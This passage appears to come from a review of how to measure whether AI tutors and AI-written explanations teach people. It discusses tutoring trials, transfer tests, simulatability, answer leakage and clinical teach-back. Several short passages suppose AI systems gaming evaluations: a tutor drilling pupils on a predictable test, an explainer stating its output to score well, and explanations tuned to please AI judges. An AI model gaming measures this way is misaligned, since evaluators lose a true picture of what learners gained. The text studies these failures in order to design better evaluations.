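On the repeated question, pupils with human tutors scored about 26 percentage points higher than pupils given hints, and it made little difference whether a person or LearnLM wrote the messages. Taken alone, this result would support a school paying for tutoring, but a tutor who gave away the answer would score close to 100%. LearnLM's instructions prohibited this, but they also included an example closing line that congratulates the pupil and sends them back "so you can select your answer". By then the pupil has found the answer in the chat and the tutor has confirmed it, so the second attempt may show only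 that the pupil can click on it.

"Misconception resolved" sounds like a better measure of understanding, but it is even more generous to guessers. A pupil who misses the repeated question gets two tries at a new one with four options. Someone who guesses and never picks the same option twice has a 1 in 3 chance on the repeated question and, failing that, a 1 in 2 chance on the new one:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

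Two thirds of pupils who simply guessed would therefore be counted as having resolved their misconception. Most pupils who received only a hint also succeeded, so a better explanation could raise the score only a little.

On the next unit, the advantage of human tutors over hints shrinks to 4.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +9.7. The interval here is the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, according to the researchers' statistical model. LearnLM's advantage over hints is 10.1 points, with an interval from +4.6 to +15.4, which excludes zero. So the choice of outcome changes both how much tutoring seems to help and whether the AI tutor looks better than the human one.

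The transfer question is the best of the three measures because the pupil answers it without help and the tutor has not discussed it. LearnLM's published instructions covered the question the pupil had missed but not the next one. However, the transfer question tests only near transfer, because pupils answer it on the same day, on the same website and in the same format, and its topic builds on the previous one. Results also depend on much besides the tutoring, since even pupils who had needed no help with the previous unit got only 69.0% of these questions right. If that is roughly the best that clearing up one misunderstanding can achieve, tutoring could improve on a hint by at most about 13 points.

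### Whether LearnLM beat the human tutors

The LearnLM team most emphasizes LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the transfer question, calling it a "clear advantage". The interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight disadvantage. The team estimates a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. That is encouraging, but a difference of this size would occur by chance about 13% of the time if the two kinds of tutoring were equally good.

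A standard calculation shows how large a trial would have to be to settle the matter. Suppose that the true success rates are 60.7% and 66.2%, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With these figures,

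n = 7.84 × (0.2386 + 0.2238) / 0.055² ≈ 1,200

The trial had 376 answers after human tutoring and 328 after LearnLM. On the same assumptions, it had about a one in three chance of detecting a true difference of 5.5 points, and could reliably detect only differences of around 10 points or more.

The figure of 1,200 is for groups of equal size, without adjusting for what pupils already knew. That adjustment could lower it a little. The calculation also treats the observed difference as the true one. If the true difference were 3 points, each group would need about 4,100 answers.

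The assumption that matters most is that every answer is independent. In fact, all 704 answers came from at most 74 pupils, or nearly ten answers each. Since the same pupils had both kinds of tutoring, differences in their ability partly cancel out. They would not cancel out if each pupil had the same kind of tutor throughout, which is the design the researchers recommend for future trials. With ten answers per pupil and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same pupil (a value chosen for illustration), the required number is multiplied by

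1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

That would mean about 2,300 answers from 230 pupils in each group.

Some features of the trial could also have distorted the comparison. Pupils went on to the next unit the same day after about 75% of human sessions but 70% of LearnLM sessions. The gap may be due to chance, but several tutors said that LearnLM's persistent questions frustrated pupils. If this made weaker pupils stop early, those who carried on would be a slightly stronger group, which would inflate LearnLM's results. Some tutors also said that they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the true difference would be larger than the measured one.

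The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that pupils did about as well with a supervised AI tutor as with a human one. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar result. It compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people learning to answer questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate courses. The gains from AI and expert human tutoring were statistically equivalent, meaning the difference fell within a margin the researchers treated as unimportant. In five of the test's seven areas, the best AI tutor did better on average than the human tutors. However, picking the best of several AI tutors overstates AI's performance, because some will do well by luck.

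The AI and human tutors differed far more in cost than in how much their students learned. One AI tutor's students gained as much as those with human tutors, and it cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

### Good solvers and good explainers

Developers already measure how many problems their AI models can solve. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, tested with 118 people whether the models that solve the most problems also teach people best. Each person discussed strategies for solving a problem with an AI model, then had to carry out a solution alone. Models that scored higher on standard tests of problem-solving tended to help people more, but there were large exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers need to work on directly.

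They call this ability "knowledge transfer", meaning transfer from the model to the person. In their experiment, people worked alone on the same problem they had just discussed, so it isn't a transfer test in the sense used here. Someone with a good memory could follow the model's plan without being able to solve a similar problem. The result does show why an evaluator has to test the human learner instead of grading an explainer on its own answers.

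### Practice scores and exam scores

Most studies of AI tutors don't test far transfer. They usually compare work done with AI against a later test without it, and even this small change can reverse the result. In the clearest example, the high school experiment in Turkey, the ordinary chatbot helped students during practice but made them do worse in the exam. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered about fifty classes in three year groups and ran over four 90-minute sessions.

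Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that the version with safeguards raised practice grades by 127%, far more than the ordinary chatbot did, but this lead had disappeared by the exam. A company that judged the two products by practice grades would have considered both successful. Bastani and colleagues explain the harm from the ordinary chatbot by saying that students used it as a "crutch", getting answers from it instead of learning to find them.

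More recent experiments show that this result depends on the circumstances. In a November 2026 review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that 52 of the hub's 1,686 papers on AI in education met their standard for reliable studies of cause and effect. AI seemed to help more when students used it to understand something new than when they had it produce work for them, but neither use improved learning consistently.

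In one of the largest studies in the review, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics practice website for 6,997 American pupils. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, the tutor improved results on one of the items they had practised. It did not improve results on a broader test taken later. Reporting only the practised item would therefore have made the tutor look like a success. The tutor also slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions.

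Safeguards against giving away answers don't always help. In a 2026 experiment by Cao and colleagues, which the review also describes, 199 American college students received feedback from an AI model. Some got the correct answer and an explanation straight away, and others got encouragement and hints first. The first group did better on the test afterwards, although the second reported more mental effort. In Turkey, by contrast, the tutor that withheld answers had done better than the ordinary chatbot. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the hints may explain the difference. The Turkish tutor worked from guidance that teachers had written, while the model in the newer study came up with its own.

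They also suggest that it matters whether students ask for explanations or for finished work. Contractor and Reyes found some support for this in their students' ChatGPT conversations. A week after the first session, everyone took a delayed test of near transfer, writing an essay without AI on a new question about the topic they had studied. On average, graders rated the essays of students who had been allowed AI 0.24 standard deviations higher. But students who had mainly asked ChatGPT to write for them had lost the advantage they showed on their first essay. These students were only 9% of AI users, probably about seven people, and they had chosen to use it that way. The result justifies a proper experiment, but it can't yet explain why other studies disagree.

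A few studies have found gains from AI in ordinary schools. In an eight-week trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, some classes used a Gemini tutor for half of their mathematics lessons. According to the review, pupils in these classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more in their scores than pupils with standard lessons. But teachers also set goals for the tutor lessons, put pupils into pairs and led class discussions, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the tutor's explanations.

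### What can go wrong with a transfer test

Researchers have no agreed way to describe how far a problem is from the lesson, and many don't try. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of studies from 2003 to 2009 which found that many of them didn't define transfer. What counts as success in one study may therefore not count in another. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a field in which some researchers think transfer is very rare, others think it is everywhere if you know where to look, and others doubt that the concept is workable. An AI company can use this confusion to claim, without saying anything false, that its tutor's students "transfer their knowledge to new problems" when they can solve last week's problem with new numbers.

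Transfer tests also produce many null results, which are hard to interpret. Learners may have understood nothing, or they may have understood the idea but not noticed that it applied, like most of the students who knew the fortress story. The study may also have been too small, as with the comparison between human tutors and hints on Eedi's next-unit question. The interval for that comparison includes zero, but the researchers still estimate a 95.5% probability that human tutors were better, so it would probably be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "no difference".

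Better transfer tests take a lot of work. Evaluators need problems that are new to the learner, about as hard as the old ones, and solvable with the idea in the explanation. They also need many learners, because the effects are often small. They may have to replace the problems regularly, since a question stops being new once it appears in a textbook or in an AI model's training data. The Eedi trial avoided most of this work by using questions that pupils would have answered anyway. That meant accepting a transfer question about a different topic, which depended only partly on what the tutor had explained.

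The LearnLM team describes the next-unit question as its best available test of durable learning, but pupils answered it on the same day as the tutoring. A later test would show more about what lasts, but it would make the trial more expensive, and learners might drop out or study the topic elsewhere in the meantime. In one study from the Stanford review, Barcaui (2025) gave 85 Brazilian students a surprise test 45 days after they had prepared a presentation. Students who had used ChatGPT did worse than those who had used traditional sources, but they had also spent much less time preparing (3.2 hours against 5.8). Such a long delay is unusual, and Walker and colleagues conclude that it is not yet known whether AI tools produce lasting gains.

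Finally, a transfer test works only if the explainer can't predict it. A tutor who expects the scraper question can drill the learner on a sandbag dropped from a rising balloon and a phone dropped in a lift, and teach the rule that the force on a dropped object always points down. The learner will then get the scraper question right, and the evaluator will record this as transfer because the explanation never mentioned a scraper. But the learner has only memorised a rule for one type of problem. An AI tutor could learn to teach this way if developers rewarded it for its students' test scores, even if it never saw the questions.

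An evaluator can look for this with a different type of problem, such as finding the total force on a puck gliding across perfectly smooth ice at a steady speed. The answer is zero, because nothing pushes the puck along and the ice holds it up against gravity. A learner who understands that motion doesn't need a force can work this out, while one who has only practised with falling objects is likely to answer "down".

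## Whether people can use or predict what a machine has learned

An AI system can learn a strategy that its users don't know, such as a faster way to find a fault in a machine. If the system then explains the strategy, an evaluator can ask people to use the strategy on new problems and to predict what the system will do. Prediction matters more to someone who has to supervise the system.

### Michie's criterion

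In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie sorted learning systems by what they can pass on to people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes his three levels. A weak system gets better at its task as it sees more data but can't explain what it has learned. A strong system also writes out what it has learned in a form people can read, such as a set of rules. An ultra-strong system must explain the task well enough that people then do better on new cases than those who studied examples by themselves.

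Ai and colleagues measure this as a difference between two averages:

explanation effect = mean score on new cases after machine explanation − mean score on new cases after self-study

Researchers randomly assign people to study either worked examples or the machine's explanation of them. Both groups then put the material away and take the same test. The explanation meets the criterion only if the group that studied it scores higher, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

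The criterion is demanding because it compares the explanation with self-study, and people can often work out a rule from examples. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that explanations even did harm when following them took more effort than solving the problem.

### Finding a fault in a circuit

Ai and colleagues used this measure in a trial of machine-written lessons on finding faults. Participants saw diagrams of electrical circuits in which batteries power lightbulbs through a network of gates. One gate is faulty, so a bulb is off. To narrow down the fault, the participant can connect an extra power source at one point, which bypasses all the gates before it. If the bulb comes on, the fault lies before that point. The best first test splits the possible faults most evenly, so that either result rules out about half of them.

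Participants chose a first test for each circuit, and the researchers scored it by the information it would provide on average. If every suspect gate is equally likely to be faulty, and p is the share of suspects in the smaller of the two groups that the test separates, the expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that separates them into four and four provides 1 bit. A split of two and six provides 0.81 bits, and a split of one and seven provides 0.54. Some circuits have no even split, so the researchers rescaled the scores to make the best available test worth 1. If the best available split is two and six, a participant who chooses one and seven scores 0.54 / 0.81 = 0.67. This scoring gives credit for sensible but imperfect choices, but it also gives poor choices high scores.

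The lessons covered only circuits, but the test had five problems each on circuits, networks of water pipes, and ordered lists. In the pipe problems, participants had to find a clog by measuring the pressure, and in the list problems they had to find a number. Halving the possibilities works for all three kinds. The pipe problems are a nearer transfer from circuits than the list problems, because pipes and clogs correspond closely to wires and faulty gates.

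The machine explanations came from several programs working in sequence. One learned the halving strategy from example circuits and wrote it as logical rules. Language models translated the rules into plain English and combined the translations into explanations. Three AI models scored the explanations on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. Experts then read the top-scoring quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

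Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 62 read these explanations, 42 read short ones by human experts, and 40 studied without any. The diagrams showed everyone how their practice answers had worked out. The two groups with explanations also saw highlights on the diagrams, so the trial couldn't have shown that the words alone produced a benefit.

The explanations had no clear benefit. If they had made no difference, gaps this large or larger between the groups would have occurred by chance 32% of the time for circuits, 85% for water pipes and 41% for lists.

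The groups were small enough to miss a useful effect. By the standard calculation, comparing 40 people with 62 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(1/40 + 1/62) ≈ 0.57 standard deviations

The trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.25, which is close to the immediate gain that Contractor and Reyes found from AI. A large average benefit from the generated explanations is unlikely, but a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

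Ai and colleagues then ran exploratory analyses to look for benefits among the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem. In this group, people given the short expert explanations scored higher on circuits than people who studied alone (effect size d = 1.08) and people given the generated explanations (d = 0.97). The latter two groups scored about the same.

These results justify another trial, but they are not evidence that expert explanations work this well. The groups averaged 19 people, so only very large differences could be statistically significant, and significant differences in groups this small tend to be overestimates. On the other two tasks, the researchers found an advantage only after dividing people further. It appeared on the list task among strong starters who spent longer reading, and on the harder water pipe problems among strong starters who read quickly.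 It is hard to see why careful reading would help with one task and quick reading with the other.

### AI judges and human learners

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use AI judges to identify which explanations teach well. Ai and colleagues conclude that the judges' scores don't predict human learning. Their main evidence is that the judges rated the generated explanations above hand-crafted templates from two earlier studies, even though those templates had helped people learn to win a game and to work out a method of sorting. The judges marked the templates down for lacking context and depth.

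The trial supports a weaker conclusion. Ai and colleagues didn't test the generated explanations of the game and the sorting method on people, so these might have taught even better than the templates. The judges had used the circuit trial's expert explanations as model answers, rather than as entries to grade. The study therefore never compares judges' scores with learners' scores for the same pair of explanations. To find out whether judges' scores predict learners' scores, researchers would have to test many explanations on people and see whether the ones judges scored higher taught more. The null results can't answer this question, because the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

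The experts' final check provides more direct evidence against relying on the judges. For one of the three lessons, the judges gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit and would have taught people a wrong strategy, so they failed even at the easier task of catching a serious error.

Ai and colleagues suspect that the generated explanations were too long for learners. They were longer and more elaborate than the experts' explanations, which gave little more than the rule for choosing a test. The judges were told to reward detail, but they weren't told to penalise an explanation for being more complicated than the task. Better instructions might help, and so might newer models, since the judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025. A developer could reasonably use AI judges to discard weak explanations before a human trial. But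 training a model to write explanations that score well with judges like these would reward detail even when it didn't help people learn.

### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Some of the knowledge inside an AI system may be new even to the best human experts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for ideas that were both new and teachable, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

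The lessons were chess positions with AlphaZero's solutions. Each grandmaster first tried some puzzles alone, then studied the solutions and tried more puzzles. The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%, according to the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues.

It is impressive that world champions could learn anything from so short a lesson, but the samples are small. Each of the four grandmasters saw 36 to 48 puzzles over the three stages, so the smallest of these gains amounts to about one puzzle. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve by chance in one out of 16 such experiments.

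The preprint describes no control group either. Without grandmasters who practised on similar positions but didn't see AlphaZero's solutions, nobody can calculate how much the explanations helped. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to an unusual kind of puzzle. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could gain points by learning the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

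### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers test whether people can predict a model's decisions by showing them new inputs and asking what the model will output. A bank clerk who supervises a loan model, for example, has to make such predictions.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that participants in a study by Chromik and colleagues, *I think I get your point, AI!* (2021), felt that they understood a model after reading explanations of its behaviour but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

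Some predictions are easy without any explanation, since anyone can guess that a model will predict a higher income for a surgeon than for a student. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) therefore tested people's intuition first. 200 people read descriptions of ten individuals and predicted each one's income category. One group then read a report containing all the explanations, while the other chose questions from a menu and received the answers in a chat window. Afterwards, both groups predicted how the model would classify the same ten individuals, without the explanations in view. The group that had asked questions did better, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

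For some AI systems, predicting the next output isn't enough, because the same move in a game may serve different goals. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a program to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the program's behaviour and asked which goal it was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

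| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the program playing from a similar position | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expected | 34.9% |
| Description of its next move | 28.7% |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced its next move | 22.5% |

Only the video was useful for all four goals. With the highlighted picture, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants were often very sure of wrong answers, and their ratings of how well they understood each explanation were unrelated to how often they were right. The answers they were more confident in were more often correct with the video but less often correct with the description of the next move. The latter result resembles the experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which people were worse at judging answers when they found a reasoning trace convincing.

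An average score can also hide how people reached the right answer. The chart of expected rewards helped people identify only one goal, losing a life, which they identified correctly about half the time. This was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could identify it from the minus signs alone.

### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can directly reveal a model's output. Suppose a loan model's explanation begins, "This application is too risky to approve." A clerk who reads it will predict a rejection without knowing what information the model used. Researchers call this leakage, and it raises the clerk's score much as a tutor raises a pupil's score by handing over the solution.

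*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a common-sense test question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion. An AI model explained its answer with the sentence "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer can tell from this sentence that the model chose exhaustion, even without seeing the question.

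Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, because it is natural to mention a conclusion while giving reasons for it. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one set of questions and 97% in another. But leakage makes it hard to tell whether the reasons helped. To separate the two, the researchers have an observer predict the model's output three times:

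- from the input alone, to show what the observer could have guessed anyway
- from the explanation alone, where a correct prediction counts as a leak
- from both together.

They then calculate how much the explanation improved on the input alone, separately for cases with and without a leak, and give the two results equal weight:

adjusted score = ½ × (improvement in leaking cases + improvement in other cases)

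The following made-up figures for 100 loan applications show how much difference this can make.

| Explanation | Applications | Correct from application alone | Correct with explanation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away the decision | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | +30 points |
| Doesn't give it away | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 92 (92%) | +22 points |

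The explanations seem to help by 22 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points. The separate rows show that explanations that don't state the decision mislead people.

Something similar happened with real explanations of common-sense answers. The observer predicted 92.3% of outputs correctly with one AI model's explanations and 90.1% with human explanations. After adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3.

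The adjustment doesn't remove leakage completely. In the loan example, the 30-point improvement still counts for half the score, although it may come entirely from people reading the decision in the explanation. If an explainer revealed every answer, there would be no other cases to average with, so the score couldn't be calculated. A simpler remedy is to take the explanations away and test people on different cases, since an explanation of one loan can't state the decision on another.

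Hase and colleagues mostly used an AI model as the observer, which raises the same doubt as the AI judges. Three of the researchers checked it by taking the observer's role for 600 items. They agreed with the AI observer about whether the explanation leaked the answer on 78% of items, but about whether it had helped, hurt or made no difference on only 58.5%. So an AI observer is better at detecting leaks than at measuring how an explanation affects a person.

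Ordinary ratings don't solve the problem. When online workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, their ratings had little relation to the adjusted scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, although this made a difference of only 0.14 to 0.19 points.

If developers reward an explainer for helping observers predict its outputs, the easiest way for it to succeed is to state the output. Hase and colleagues tried rewarding accurate predictions while penalising explanations that gave away the answer by themselves. In one of these experiments, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2% and the adjusted score rose from −1.3 to 3.1, an increase that could be due to chance. They warn that such training might also produce explanations that suit an AI observer better than a human one.

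### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also understand the words of an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that predicts heart attacks and lists cholesterol as the biggest factor in a patient's result. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would reduce the risk enough. But the explanation shows only what contributed to this prediction, not how the prediction would change if the patient's cholesterol were lower.

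Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied such mistakes with a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They interviewed nine people, who usually read correctly what an explanation showed. When a question went beyond it, they rarely noticed, and made up an assumption that let them answer. One participant saw that three details had counted against an applicant and concluded that "we need to increase them". (This may be part of what went wrong in Chromik's study, where people took the reasons for single decisions to be general rules.)

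The researchers then tested 316 people with questions that included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". This was the right answer to six of the ten questions. One type of explanation showed how much each detail had contributed to the applicant's score. People who had seen only this explanation answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised just 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. The other type was a set of curves showing how the score would change if one detail changed. With these, people recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable questions. A test with only answerable questions would have missed most of this misunderstanding.

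Other participants could question a chatbot before the test. It told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and showed them another explanation that could. During the test, without the chatbot, they recognised 65.7% and 60.6% of the unanswerable questions. They also did better on the answerable questions, which suggests they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. However, they spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for some of the gain. They did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand.

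### Teaching people how language models work

Some tools try to show how a model works inside rather than explain its individual decisions. PatchLens lets people without technical training view and change a language model's intermediate states. For example, a user can copy part of the model's internal state for a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into its processing of a sentence about the Colosseum, and see the predicted city change from Rome to Paris. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the parts of a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 61 people without an AI background to one of the two tools, then gave them 13 multiple-choice questions on how language models produce text.

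PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more, so it doesn't settle which tool taught more. Participants also took no pre-test, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

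The test may have put PatchLens users at a disadvantage. All the options for one question mentioned the model's "weights", a term that only Transformer Explainer had taught, and this question accounted for about a quarter of the gap. The test also didn't ask anyone to predict the effect of changing a model's internal state, which is the skill PatchLens users had practised. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 others. PatchLens users may therefore have learned something about experimenting with models that the test didn't cover.

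Both groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer, although the Transformer Explainer group scored higher on the test. Within each group, however, people who rated themselves higher tended to get more questions right.

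## Teach-back, from clinics to AI graders

In teach-back, learners explain the material in their own words, which can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to write a question about. A multiple-choice answer shows only which option a learner picked, not how they reached it. Much of the research on teach-back comes from medicine, where a patient may act on a misunderstood instruction for months.

### How clinicians use it

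A doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* recalled a man with diabetes who was taking glipizide. The doctor asked him to "add" a second drug, metformin. Three months later his blood sugar was still high, because he had stopped taking glipizide, thinking metformin was meant to replace it. The doctor believed teach-back could have helped.

AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, describes the procedure as a loop:

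1. The clinician explains one small part of the information.
2. The clinician asks the patient to restate it, for example with "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?"
3. The clinician listens for anything missing or wrong.
4. If there is a gap, the clinician explains that part again in a different way.
5. The clinician asks again, and moves on once the patient can describe it correctly.

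Asking "Do you understand?" doesn't count as teach-back, because patients are likely to say yes whether they understand or not. Coleman (2026) warns in *Does that make sense?* that relying on patients' own reports of understanding undermines the quality and safety of care. AHRQ adds that patients who repeat the clinician's words may not have understood them. Patients can look at a handout while they answer, but they shouldn't read it aloud.

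Teach-back goes back to the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who developed conversation theory in the 1970s. Pask thought of learning as a conversation in which teacher and student come to agree on what a topic means. To show understanding, the student had to teach the topic back, explaining how it works and why, by deriving it from other things they knew. A student who understands a topic this way can rebuild it after forgetting how the teacher explained it.

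The clinical version is less demanding. A patient who says "one pill in the morning and one at night" passes, even if they don't know what the pills do. Repeating the instructions correctly is often enough for safety, but many clinical teach-backs are therefore retention tests, since the clinician has just stated the answer.

### Teach-back as a way of teaching

Doctors don't often check what patients have understood. Schillinger and colleagues (2003), in *Closing the loop*, analysed recordings of visits between 38 doctors and 74 patients who had diabetes and difficulty with health information. In 12 of 61 visits, the doctor checked whether the patient recalled or understood a new concept. Doctors checked 15 of the 124 new concepts.

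After Schillinger and colleagues adjusted for other differences, patients whose doctors checked their understanding had about 15 times the odds of good blood sugar control. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 111, so the size of any benefit is almost unknown. There may also be no benefit, and the association may have other explanations. Doctors who check may be better in other ways, and patients who manage their diabetes well may be easier to have such conversations with.

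Trials that assign some patients to teach-back give better evidence. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, reviewed 20 studies, nine of them randomised trials, and judged teach-back effective in 19. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because they rated only four studies as high quality and seven as weak, and the outcomes ranged from knowledge to happiness to hospital readmissions. Many patients also received a lot of extra teaching. In one study, women with breast cancer had eight to eleven sessions of up to two hours each, so the benefit may not have come from restating what they were taught.

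The effect on knowledge may also be short-lived. In one study of 171 people with diabetes, those who did teach-back after an educational programme recalled more right after it than those who had only the programme, but two weeks later they did no better. In another study, of 83 people with diabetes, the teach-back group still knew more after six weeks.

More recent reviews also disagree about whether teach-back improves knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge among the outcomes that improved most consistently. But *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of trials with adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge. The meta-analysis did find improvements in health behaviour and in self-efficacy, people's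 confidence that they can manage. The evidence was of low quality, but if the pattern is real, teach-back can raise people's confidence without improving their knowledge.

Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with parents and other carers and found the clearest benefit in measuring the right dose of a child's medicine. Most of those trials combined teach-back with aids such as pictures or a dosing syringe. A trial with 85 carers isolated the effect of teach-back by giving everyone the same picture-based advice on how much toothpaste to use, then asking only some of them to teach it back. Teaching it back made no significant difference to how much toothpaste they put on the brush.

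### Teach-back as a measurement

Teach-back could be a good test even if it taught nothing. The clinical research offers little evidence on this, because reviews such as those by Talevski and colleagues and by Yen and Leasure (*Use and Effectiveness of the Teach-Back Method in Patient Education*, 2019) looked at teach-back as a form of education.

In teach-back, the clinician keeps explaining until the patient gets it right, so the last answer is almost always correct. In a study of 42 people with asthma or another lung disease, 86% used their inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back and everyone did after two. The final 100% is good for the patients but doesn't measure how clear the original explanation was. To grade an explainer, the evaluator should record the learner's first attempt, before any correction.

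A person who explains an instruction correctly on the first try may still be unable to carry it out. According to AHRQ, many patients who correctly say how much medicine they will take make mistakes when asked to measure out the dose. AHRQ therefore recommends a "show-me" version of teach-back for practical skills, in which patients use the actual pills or inhaler to demonstrate what they will do.

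### Why explaining exposes false confidence

People often discover that they don't understand something only when they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

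Participants rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Researchers who later used the data to plan a new study put the effect at d = 0.49. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests this may be because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. The question "How does this work?" can refer to either kind of knowledge.

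Chatbots may strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on this and related errors, suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Asking them to explain with the chatbot closed would test this belief.

The drop in confidence may not show how much a person has failed to understand, because trying to explain one thing can also lower confidence about others. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with a total of 831 people. Participants tried to explain one thing and then rated their understanding of several. After trying to explain how a zip works, for instance, they also said they knew less about how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, so the drop was not just a result of rating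 the same things twice.

Trying to explain something therefore seems to make people less confident in their knowledge in general. A learner who becomes less confident after teach-back may have found a gap in their knowledge of forces, or may feel less knowledgeable about everything. Someone has to grade the learner's explanation to find out which.

### What a graded explanation measures

Some evidence suggests that such grades reflect more than a marker's taste. In *Allow Me to Explain* (Modrek and Lombrozo, 2024), 127 children aged 10 to 12 were asked to use data about imaginary astronauts to work out which of four factors, such as fitness and family size, affected an astronaut's performance, and to explain each conclusion. They could earn one point for justifying their conclusions, one for referring to the data, and one for using the data correctly and consistently in all four explanations.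 When a second person marked a tenth of the answers, the two markers largely agreed.

Modrek and Lombrozo then compared these grades with the children's state test results over two years. Among children with the same results in the first year, those whose explanation grade was one standard deviation higher scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in mathematics the next year and 0.13 higher in English. First-year results were a much stronger predictor than explanation grades. A second study looked at 20,384 older pupils, and their reports about their own explaining also predicted later results.

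Neither study shows that explaining caused the better results. Explanations about astronauts predicted English results almost as well as they predicted mathematics results, so the grade probably reflects a general skill, such as reasoning from evidence or putting thoughts into words. Modrek and Lombrozo suggest that this skill carries over between subjects. That would help schools but make the grade less useful to an evaluator, because a learner with the skill may get a good grade for explaining forces without having learned much about them.

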